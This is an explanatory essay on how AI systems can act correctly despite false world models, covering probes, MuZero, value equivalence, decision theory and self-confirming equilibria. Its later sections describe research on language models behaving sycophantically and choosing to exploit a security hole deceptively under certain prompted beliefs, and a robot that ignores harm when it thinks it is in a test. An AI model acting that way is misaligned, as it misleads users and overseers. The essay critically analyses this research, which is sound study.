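# Correct Behaviour from Wrong World Models in AI Systems

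## What counts as a world model, and what it means for one to be wrong

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever inside a system represents the state of its environment or predicts the results of an action. Chess programs, delivery robots and chatbots may all contain one. Often the model forms during training without anyone programming it, and it is spread over millions or billions of numbers, so people have to judge it mostly by the system's behaviour. Good behaviour suggests a good model, but a system can also behave well when its model is wrong.

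Suppose a delivery robot always takes parcels across a river by ferry because its map wrongly marks the bridge as unsafe. The ferry is also faster at every hour the robot works, so a robot with a correct map would take it too. The parcels arrive on time, and a year of delivery logs would look the same for either robot. If the ferry stopped running, the robot with the correct map would cross the bridge, while the other would turn back with its parcels.

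How much does correct behaviour reveal about a system's world model, and what will a system with a false world model do once conditions change? The answers depend on what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

### The present state, or the effects of actions

In one sense a world model represents how things stand now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this sense an exact form, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their example. Its network turns camera images into motor commands. Somewhere in between, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) may encode the robot's place on a floor plan. Write α for the process that turns a state of the world w into input data, f₁ for the part of the network that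 turns data into activations, and φ for the function that reduces the real living room to a dot on the plan. The activations contain a world model if some readout g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Both g and φ must be simple functions. Without that restriction, every network would qualify, since one could pick any g and let φ be whatever function resulted. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read the floor plan directly from the camera image or the motor commands. If one could, finding the floor plan in the network's intermediate layers would show little about what the network had learned.

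In the other sense, a world model predicts consequences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation P̂(s′ | s, a) of the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, provided the error stays below some bound ε. Planning needs this kind of model, because a dot on a floor plan doesn't show where the vacuum cleaner will be after a left turn. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) illustrates the difference with a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas: a map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, an orrery with moving parts shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can calculate how a heavier Sun would change the Earth's orbit.

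Either kind of model can be wrong while the other is right. The delivery robot might correctly record hairline cracks in the bridge and wrongly predict that the deck will collapse under it. Errors also travel. A system that sees only part of its environment has to estimate the rest, and Zhu sets out the standard recursion for doing so:

p(sₜ | hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) ∫ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) p(sₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁) dsₜ₋₁

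Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to time t, and oₜ is the newest observation. The system runs its last estimate of the state through its predictor of consequences, then corrects the result using oₜ. A bad predictor therefore also makes the estimate of the current state inaccurate, unless good observations keep correcting it.

Every model leaves things out, and an omission does not by itself make a model wrong. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a representation used to decide whether a drawer will open can ignore the texture of the wood, but it has to track the latch. A model is wrong, then, when the system relies on it for an answer and gets a false one. A wrong model can still be useful. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a model can distort its subject and still be adequate for a particular job.

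### Whether networks have beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether any neural network literally has beliefs, such as the robot's supposed belief that the bridge is unsafe, largely because they disagree about what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well by supposing that it has them and acts rationally on them, whatever its internal workings. Other accounts require an internal state with the right content and the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both requirements, representations and dispositions to act, and argue that large language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that language agents, which keep their memories and plans as English text, would have beliefs on a wide range of accounts. Psychofunctionalists may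 still disagree, because they tie belief to the kind of internal organisation that psychology finds in people, and these machines are organised very differently.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because a language model learns to predict tokens (words or pieces of words), any implicit beliefs it has concern statistical correlations between tokens, not bridges or rivers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was trained to do does not settle how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in many domains because doing so improved their fitness. This reply defeats the inference from training, but it does not show that any network has beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open.

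They offer four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where the system ought to be right. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the verdict and negating the sentence reverses it. It should take the same form across subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the system must use it in producing its output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

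Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural side of the question. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, among them probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, read as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no choice the assumed link was

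logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, so that a firmer belief always makes the matching action likelier. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some outputs ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Weaker models did much worse. Simply asking one of the best models for its probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full inference. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every number and still deny that the models believe anything, and their tests cover single decisions only, not long tasks.

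A belief, for an AI system, is an internal state that represents something as true and helps to guide action. This working definition draws on both camps without settling their dispute. The entry in the robot's map is a belief in this sense, but calling it one implies nothing about whether the robot is conscious. A stated belief is what a system reports that it believes, which may differ from what it actually believes. Beliefs can belong to a single run of a model as well as to its trained parameters. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, the particular train of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave.

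### Five conditions that behaviour can hide

Researchers have two main tools for looking beyond a model's behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact, such as "the bridge is safe", from a network's activations. An intervention is a change to the activations, the context or the environment, made to see its effects. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an intervention on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a pattern of activation that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

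A third way to learn something is to wait for, or arrange, a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. The cancelled ferry is an example. It causes some of the following robots to behave differently from the others, although all of them have the same flawless record until that day.

| Condition | What the robot contains | What it does when the ferry stops |
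|---|---|---|
| No model, only heuristics | A rule: follow the signs to the terminal | Drives to the terminal and waits |
| False model | A map that marks the sound bridge as unsafe | Turns back |
| Accurate model, not used | A correct bridge survey that the route planner never reads | Turns back |
| Model accurate in patches | A correct map of the near bank and the bridge, guesswork beyond | Crosses, then gets lost |
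| Accurate model in unfamiliar terms | Correct crossing data with no entry for "bridge" | Crosses and delivers |

A heuristic is a local rule that gives the right answer in a limited range of cases without representing why it is right. Mitchell's example is a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. In its training photographs, a ruler appeared more often beside malignant lesions, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The extreme case is a lookup table. Li and colleagues point out that one could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. Freeborn suggests a test from information theory, in which a hypothesis H captures a pattern in data D only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is length in bits. This means that the hypothesis, plus whatever it fails to explain, must take fewer bits to state than the data alone.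 A lookup table fails this test, but the ruler rule might well pass, so Freeborn also requires predictions to stay the same when someone varies a feature that should not matter, for example by cropping out the ruler.

A system with a false model has an internal state that misrepresents the world. This is hard to establish, because a state that doesn't match the facts may be noise or may represent something else. Herrmann and Levinstein start with questions that a capable system should get right, much as an interpreter of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining. They would look for systematic errors only once the method works. They also see little point in calling a misrepresentation a belief if it makes no difference to performance. The robot's map entry meets this requirement, because correcting it on the day of the cancelled ferry would change the robot's route.

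The robot with the unread survey behaves exactly like the one with the false map, so we can tell them apart only by examining their internals. Language models also sometimes fail to use information they encode. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported on about 97 per cent of yes-or-no questions about causes, while the model itself answered correctly about half the time, often falling back on common sense. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models encoded new meanings defined in a prompt but had trouble applying them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can get models to use such representations. However, *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) warns that a probe can exploit information that the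 model does not use successfully when it generates text, so a successful probe is no evidence that the model had already solved the problem internally.

World models may normally be accurate only in some areas. Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which is valid for some states of the world and inactive in others. Freeborn describes a small network that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It handled other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. Freeborn calls the general pattern fractured understanding, meaning competence made of fragments that are each reliable in their own area. The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* similarly describes language models as "a bunch of fragments". A single network can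 also contain both partial world models and simple heuristics, as seems to be the case in Othello-GPT, which was trained on the moves of a board game. Beckmann and Queloz therefore advise asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than judging language models as a class.

The last robot is the easiest to misjudge because its model is true but uses unusual notation. Suppose it measures position in wheel-turns along tilted axes and stores each stretch of ground as one number that combines slope, load limit and wind. A fixed conversion would turn these numbers into true statements about the route. Freeborn calls such a conversion a structure-preserving mapping, meaning that relations between elements of the model match relations between things in the world, at least those that bear on the prediction. An engineer who probed the model for "bridge" might find nothing and wrongly conclude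 that the robot was ignorant or mistaken.

The conversion must be fixed in advance. If analysts could choose a new one each time the model gave a wrong answer, no model could ever be false. Freeborn therefore counts only conversions that are in place when the system goes into use, and excludes any chosen afterwards to explain its successes. A model is false if its answers stay wrong under the fixed conversion.

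### Mistakes about itself, and mistakes that do harm

So far the robot has been wrong about the bridge, but it could instead have a perfect map and be wrong about its own situation. For example, it could wrongly believe that it is in a simulation or that its operators have forbidden it to use the bridge. A situation belief is a belief about whether the system is being tested, whether its environment is real, or what it is authorised to do. In Zhu's formalism, an agent generally cannot observe which environment it is in and has to infer this from its history, so "this is a test" can be a wrong conclusion like any other. A wrong situation belief has wider effects than a wrong map entry. A robot that mistakes the street for a simulation may correctly predict that it will hit a pedestrian and disregard the prediction. Situation beliefs are also relevant to the security incidents of 2026.

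That robot illustrates the difference between competent behaviour, which achieves the task, and safe behaviour, which avoids serious harm. The original robot is safe despite its false map, because the error makes it overcautious and the worst outcome is a late parcel. If the facts were reversed, so that the bridge was rotten and the map marked it as sound, the robot would still take the ferry every day because it is quicker. Neither error would show in the delivery log, but the second is dangerous because the robot would drive onto the rotten bridge when the ferry stopped.

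Requiring more competence does not reliably remove the dangerous kind of error. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictor of its environment, but their guarantee is weakest for rare events. Unless the agent is perfect and its goals can be arbitrarily long, it may not need to have learned some low-probability transitions at all, such as a bridge giving way once in ten thousand crossings.

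## How a wrong model can choose the right actions

An agent that plans uses its world model to estimate the value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so an error changes its behaviour only if it changes which action ranks first. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the best action is better than the runner-up by more than 2ε, the agent chooses correctly. Much larger errors can also be harmless if they raise the estimate for the best action or lower the estimates for the others. The delivery robot is badly wrong about the bridge, but its error only lowers the estimated value of an option that was already worse than the ferry.

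Correct behaviour can also come from two mistakes that offset each other, as when an agent overestimates how likely a harm is and underestimates how severe it would be. An agent that never tries an option gets no evidence about it, so the agent can keep a false belief about that option through years of good results.

### Errors that make no difference to the decision

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, theorists have worked out which errors a planner can afford. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state s is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

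v_π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₖ is the reward k steps later, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent with a model can compute this value in stages. It starts from any guess v at the value of each state and improves the guess with the Bellman operator,

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where the policy picks the action A and the environment produces the next state S′. Repeating the operation turns any starting guess into the true value function v_π.

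A model has a Bellman operator of its own, T̃_π, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

The larger the two sets, the harder the condition is to meet. If they contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes. Grimm and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, proper value equivalence, which looks only at the final values:

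ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value of π according to the model. Many models can satisfy this even when Π contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for any such model is also optimal in the real environment.

These models can make any prediction, however wrong, about a part of the state that never affects future rewards, such as the background of an image. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification".

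Grimm and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail if Π omits even one policy. If that policy is the only optimal one and the model undervalues it, planning with the model will produce a worse policy. The delivery robot's map has this defect because it undervalues the bridge route, which becomes the best policy on the day the ferry stops.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans with a model that has to predict only the quantities used in planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three components. A representation function turns recent observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and a new hidden state.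 A prediction function computes a value and a policy prior from each hidden state, where the policy prior is a first guess at which actions are worth considering.

MuZero chooses moves by tree search. It runs many hypothetical sequences of actions through the dynamics function, concentrates on the promising ones, and favours the first move that the search visited most often. In training, the model runs five steps forward along recorded play, and the loss adds up its errors in predicting the rewards, the values and the moves that the search preferred. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board or screen, so the hidden states can represent the game in any way that predicts those three quantities well.

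This was enough for superhuman play. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero was not. It also beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the actual rules, even at ten seconds a move, about 100 times longer than the searches in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models may have been less accurate.

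There is some theoretical reason to expect MuZero's model to be value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper limit on its error in proper value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For many states and sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total reward the real game gave.

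Predictions for the policy that had collected the training data were almost perfect one or two steps ahead and got steadily worse further out. They were worse still for other policies. Among all possible short sequences of actions, those the agent was less likely to take had larger errors. When models saved early in training were used to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the estimated values were badly wrong. A model with this fault is a poor guide to improvement, because a search that relies on it can't identify better policies.

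The policy prior turns out to compensate for much of this. At each point in the tree, MuZero's search picks the action with the highest score

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a)),

where z is the hidden state, Q the estimated value of the action, π(a | z) the prior, c a weighting factor, and N counts visits to the state or to the action. An action with a tiny prior gets almost no bonus and few visits. When He and colleagues replaced the prior with one that treated all actions alike, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. They then checked Cart Pole more closely and found that the prior kept the search on sequences whose values the model predicted more accurately.

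MuZero therefore chooses well partly because its learned policy guides its search toward situations that its model predicts correctly. Without such a guide, a planner may choose actions whose value its model overestimates. But He and colleagues studied only three fairly simple games, and in the planning tests they replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. So their results don't contradict the finding that MuZero planned as well with its learned model as with perfect rules in Go.

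Some of the inaccuracy may come from the training method. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that MuZero-style losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

### Training on the wrong observations

MuZero needs its predicted values to be roughly right, because its search uses them. A language-model agent may depend much less on its predictions. Developers sometimes train these agents to predict what the environment will return after each action, on the theory that better prediction leads to better decisions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory by training agents to make wrong predictions.

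Che and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two text environments, ALFWorld, which sets household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which sets simple experiments. In one version of the training, the model earned a reward whenever its prediction was close enough to the real next observation. In another, they shuffled the targets, so the model earned its reward for matching a real observation from some other moment. In a third, a coin toss decided each reward. The results below are for ALFWorld when the prompt listed the permitted actions at every step.

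| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Success on one attempt (%) | Tasks solved within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 |
| True next observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 |
| Coin toss | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 |

Training on mismatched observations left the model worse at prediction than it was at the start, but tripled its success rate. Training on true observations instead gave a success rate only 2.75 points higher.

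Che and colleagues report that prediction accuracy was 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points lower in models trained on the mismatched targets than in models trained on true ones. A second language model judged which predictions were correct. The largest gap was on ScienceWorld, and the smallest was on ALFWorld with a different training method, in which a copy of the model that has seen the target supplies the training signal. Across the same comparisons, success on a first attempt differed by 0.51 to 2.75 points.

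The ScienceWorld agents almost always failed, with success rates of 1.65 per cent after true targets and 1.14 per cent after mismatched ones, so mismatched targets could not have lowered the rate by much. The maximum of 2.75 points also leaves out the ALFWorld tests in which the prompt did not list the permitted actions. In those tests, the reinforcement-learning agent that had trained on mismatched observations succeeded more often than the one that had trained on true observations, 14.52 per cent to 8.95. So the evidence that false predictions do little harm comes mainly from one small model in one environment, though it is strong for that environment.

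Much of the improvement seems to come from better habits. Before training, the ALFWorld agent spent about a quarter of its steps repeating the same actions and getting the same observations. After any of the three kinds of training, this fell to between 2 and 3 per cent. The trained agents also made fewer invalid moves and compared alternatives more often. In one example, a mismatched agent was at an open microwave, holding an apple. In its written reasoning, it predicted that heating the apple there wouldn't work, considered the stove, then decided to try the microwave anyway. The apple heated up and the agent finished the task.

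A value-equivalent model is right about everything the planner uses, whereas these agents seem to choose most of their actions without relying on the predictions they give when asked. Accurate predictions still had some effect, since true targets gave a higher first-attempt success rate than coin tosses in the table above. The judge also saw only the agents' written predictions, and training on mismatched targets may have changed those while leaving a better model of the household inside the network.

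### False beliefs that preferences cancel out

Someone who wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices has to assume something about its preferences. In the standard theory, an agent gives each state s of the world a probability p(s), gives each outcome x a utility u(x), and chooses the act f with the highest expected utility,

Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were doing this calculation, with a unique probability for every event. The theorem appears to let an observer read beliefs from behaviour.

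The uniqueness depends on the way the formula is written, however. The utility u(x) doesn't mention the state, so an outcome has to be worth the same in all of them. An umbrella is worth more in the rain. If utility can depend on the state, the agent maximises Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s), s), and the probabilities are no longer unique. Take any positive numbers k(s) for which the products k(s)p(s) add up to 1, and define

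p′(s) = k(s) · p(s) and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s).

The k(s) cancels in every term, so an agent with beliefs p′ and utilities u′ makes exactly the same choices as one with p and u. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but this doesn't rule out p′ and u′, because the order can stay the same while the differences in utility grow or shrink.

Further assumptions can restore a unique answer in some cases. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of axioms for preferences that vary with the state. The system that Edi Karni and David Schmeidler first designed can guarantee a unique result, but the other can't because it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability.

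Suppose two agents look after identical machines. The first gives a fault a probability of 10 per cent and puts its cost at 100. The second puts the probability at 50 per cent and the cost at 20. Both expect to lose 10 if they do nothing, since 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 × 20, so both will pay up to 10 for a service that prevents the fault. If the first agent is right about both numbers, the second still makes the right decision about every service contract, because its probability is five times too high and its cost is five times too low, and the two errors cancel.

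Now an inspection shows that the fault is certain without a repair, which costs 50. The first agent pays for the repair to avoid losing 100. The second expects to lose only 20 without it, so it refuses and loses 100.

Some changes would have left the two agents acting alike. If a better part halved the risk, and both agents halved their probabilities, each would pay up to 5. Evidence generally affects them unequally. Suppose a warning light is nine times as likely to come on when a fault is coming as when it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the light coming on multiplies each agent's odds of a fault by nine. The first agent's probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so it will pay up to 50 for the service. The second agent's rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so it will pay only up to 18.

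Correcting only one of the two errors can make the agent's decisions worse. If an engineer corrected the inflated probability to 10 per cent but missed the other error, the second agent would pay at most 2 for a service worth 10.

A bet could have exposed the second agent sooner. For a ticket that pays 100 if the fault occurs, the first agent would pay up to 10 and the second up to 50. But this test is reliable only if money is worth the same to the agent whether or not the machine breaks. A third agent could also put the risk at 50 per cent, but value each unit of money at 0.2 if the fault occurs and 1.8 if it doesn't, so that the loss of 100 counts as 20. It would pay up to 10 for the service, up to 10 for the ticket, and up to 100 for the repair once the fault is certain, as the first agent would. New evidence multiplies the odds of a fault by the same factor for both, so they still agree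 after the warning light comes on.

The third agent's false belief never leads it to choose badly. The belief does harm only if someone uses its probability elsewhere. Separating beliefs from values matters in hospitals because a good medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's preferences, and the doctor's choices reveal only a mixture of the doctor's own beliefs and values.

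The same difficulty applies to an AI system whose goals nobody has written down. If developers train a system only on whether its choices turn out well, the training constrains the product of probability and utility but neither factor separately. The second agent would pass any amount of training on service contracts. The formula that Smolin and Wilder used for yes-or-no decisions has a similar gap, because if logit(z) rises by the same amount in every case and α falls to compensate, all the predicted decisions stay the same. Their other questions, which asked for probabilities directly, provide information that the decisions can't. The theorems that recover a world model from an agent's policy avoid the problem by specifying the agent's goals in advance.

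### Beliefs that never meet contrary evidence

The second maintenance agent would have learned more by leaving some machines alone and counting the faults, but it always buys the service when the price is low enough. Game theorists have studied how false beliefs survive in this way. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about moves that nobody makes, because no player ever sees evidence against them. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy has to be a best response to what the others would really do.

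The delivery robot fits this description if one treats the river, the ferry and the bridge as the other player. Its one false belief is about a route it never tries. If the bridge were ten minutes faster than the ferry, the robot would lose ten minutes on every trip, and its experience would support its false belief just as well. Self-confirmation therefore explains why a belief lasts, but whether the behaviour is right depends on facts about the route the robot never takes.

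*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such beliefs "superstitions" and finds them in economic policy too. The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government changes its policy to exploit it. A central bank might believe that higher inflation would permanently reduce unemployment, and it will find no evidence against this in its own records as long as it keeps inflation low.

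Knowing other people's incentives can also help correct a wrong model, without experiment. In a refinement by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to work out how those opponents would respond to an untried move. Similarly, a robot that knew city inspectors lose their jobs for leaving a dangerous bridge open could infer that an open bridge is probably safe.

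In all these cases the agent could have discovered the truth by looking. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced a broader concept in 2016, Berk-Nash equilibrium, for agents that cannot represent the truth at all. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to language models. The agent has a fixed family of models Q_θ, one for each setting of a parameter θ, and the true process Q may lie outside the family. If the agent takes each action a with frequency π(a), it ends up with the models that fit its own experience best:

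Θ*(π) = the values of θ that minimise Σₐ π(a) · D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a model's predictions fit the real outcomes of an action. The weight π(a) means that mistakes about actions the agent never takes don't count. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if an agent that always takes it would learn a belief under which it is the best action. The agent may still be wrong about what it sees every day, as long as no model in its family does better.

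Xu and colleagues also use a looser notion, rationalizability. To find the rationalizable actions, they start with all actions, remove any that no belief learnable from the remaining actions could justify, and repeat until no more can be removed. A Bayesian learner of the kind they describe will eventually take only rationalizable actions, though it may keep switching between them.

### *Epistemic Traps* and language models

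The first application is to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree or correct the user, and it wants approval. Its true chance of approval is p_S if it agrees and p_H if it is honest. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can't represent these as separate numbers. It believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it treats any success of one as evidence against the other. They show that the best-fitting value is

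θ* = π_S · p_S + π_H · (1 − p_H),

where π_S and π_H are the frequencies with which the agent agrees and corrects.

Suppose users approve of honesty 80 per cent of the time and of agreement 60 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that honesty would get 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects the user sees 80 per cent approval, concludes that agreement would get 20 per cent, and stays honest. Both are wrong about the action they don't take, but the honest agent still does the right thing. Whether an agent ends up honest or agreeing depends on how it started.

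If both approval rates are below one half, neither behaviour is stable. Suppose agreement gets 30 per cent approval and honesty gets 40. While the agent is agreeing, it infers that honesty would get 70 per cent, so it switches. Once it is honest, it infers that agreement would get 60 per cent and switches back. Honesty is the only possible outcome when its approval rate, p_H, is above one half and the rate for agreement, p_S, is below it. An agent with a correct model would choose honesty whenever p_H > p_S. The same algebra applies to hallucination, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

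The proofs are sound, but their conclusions depend almost entirely on the assumption that the agent has a one-number model. An agent that could store two separate approval rates, and had tried both actions often enough, would learn both rates. Xu and colleagues offer the one-number model as a representative simplification but do not measure whether any language model thinks this way.

The second application, to deception, is closer to the idea of an untested belief. Honesty earns a certain reward V_H. Deception earns a larger reward V_S if it succeeds and a penalty V_F if someone catches it. The agent should deceive only if the risk of being caught is below the threshold

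p* = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

Xu and colleagues assume that the true risk is above this threshold, so honesty is the better choice. The agent, however, can only believe that the risk has a value within a certain range. If it tries deception and sees how often deception fails, it moves to the belief in that range nearest the truth. If it stays honest, it learns nothing about the risk and can keep any belief in the range.

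The test used a game in which the agent either exploits a security hole or reports it. The rewards were 100 for an exploit that succeeded, −100 for one that failed and 10 for a report, which puts the threshold at a 45 per cent risk of failure. Three system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gave the models the three ranges of belief in the table. The second and third columns show the theory's numbers for a true risk of 70 per cent.

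| Range of believed risk | Belief after trying deception | Expected reward from deception | Prediction | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 10% | 80 | Deceives | Deceived almost every time, even at a true risk of 100% |
| 10–60% | 60% | −20 | Either action can occur | Deceived at intermediate rates, less often as the true risk rose |
| 90–100% | 90% | −80 | Stays honest | Almost never deceived, even at a true risk of zero |

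The optimistic agent in the first row sees plenty of evidence against its belief, but cannot represent a risk above 10 per cent. The pessimistic agent in the last row never collects any evidence. It acts correctly when the risk is high, and would act the same way if its belief were false.

From these results Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and that changing the size of rewards cannot secure it. They recommend building agents that are unable to form optimistic beliefs about the chances of deception. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that the set of persistent behaviours stays the same as long as the true risk is above the threshold. The threshold itself depends on the rewards. With the other payoffs unchanged, a penalty of more than 800 would lower it below 10 per cent, and the optimistic agent would stop deceiving once it had learned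 the highest risk it could believe in. A prize of more than 1,000 would raise the threshold above 90 per cent, and a pessimistic agent that put the risk at exactly 90 per cent would begin to deceive.

The experiments don't support the broader claim either. Xu and colleagues ran them on six models from four developers, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the models could see the results of the last ten. In the sycophancy experiment, behaviour followed the approval rates much as the theory predicts. The models were honest when only honesty had a high approval rate, sycophantic when only agreement did, variable when both did, and unstable when neither did. This is evidence that rewards affect behaviour, but one would also expect it from a heuristic with no world model that repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. Such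 a heuristic switches constantly when both actions usually fail, and tends to repeat the same action when both usually succeed.

In the deception experiment the payoffs never changed, so the results can't show that beliefs matter more than the size of rewards. The prompts also make the results harder to interpret. The optimistic prompt cast the model as a hacker who thinks the risk is below 10 per cent and told it "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored its failures was following instructions. The pessimistic prompt told the model that safety was its highest priority, which changes its preferences as well as its beliefs, so the honest behaviour could come from either. The theory permits both actions for the agents in the middle row, so no mixture of the two could have contradicted it.

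The experiment shows that a few sentences in a prompt can keep a model acting on a false belief while the evidence against it is plainly visible, and this worked on all six models. Changing the payoffs could help show whether the models were reasoning from the belief or only playing a part. If the penalty rose to 1,000, an agent that really put the risk at 10 per cent would expect to lose 10 from each exploit and would switch to reporting. A model that was only playing a reckless hacker would probably keep exploiting.

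## When competence requires an accurate model

A false model does least harm to an agent that faces few kinds of decision. The delivery robot only has to cross one river, and it can take the ferry every day. If it also had to work on days without a ferry, carry heavier loads and meet deadlines on the far bank, more of its map would affect its results, and the wrong entry would start to cause failed deliveries. Several theorems show that an agent that does well enough over a wide enough range of goals or conditions must have accurate information about its environment, though the theorems leave a surprising amount of room for error.

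### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known early result of this kind, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. This is much weaker than what many people take it to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

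Conant and Ashby interpret this function as a model of the system. But as Richens and colleagues note, the function can be constant, so a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify. The delivery robot, which boards the ferry whatever the condition of the bridge, would count as a model of the crossing. The theorem also has an odd standard of success, since a regulator is good if it keeps the entropy of the outcome low, which makes the outcome predictable. A robot that failed every delivery in the same way would meet that standard.

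### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt prove a result closer to the popular reading. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

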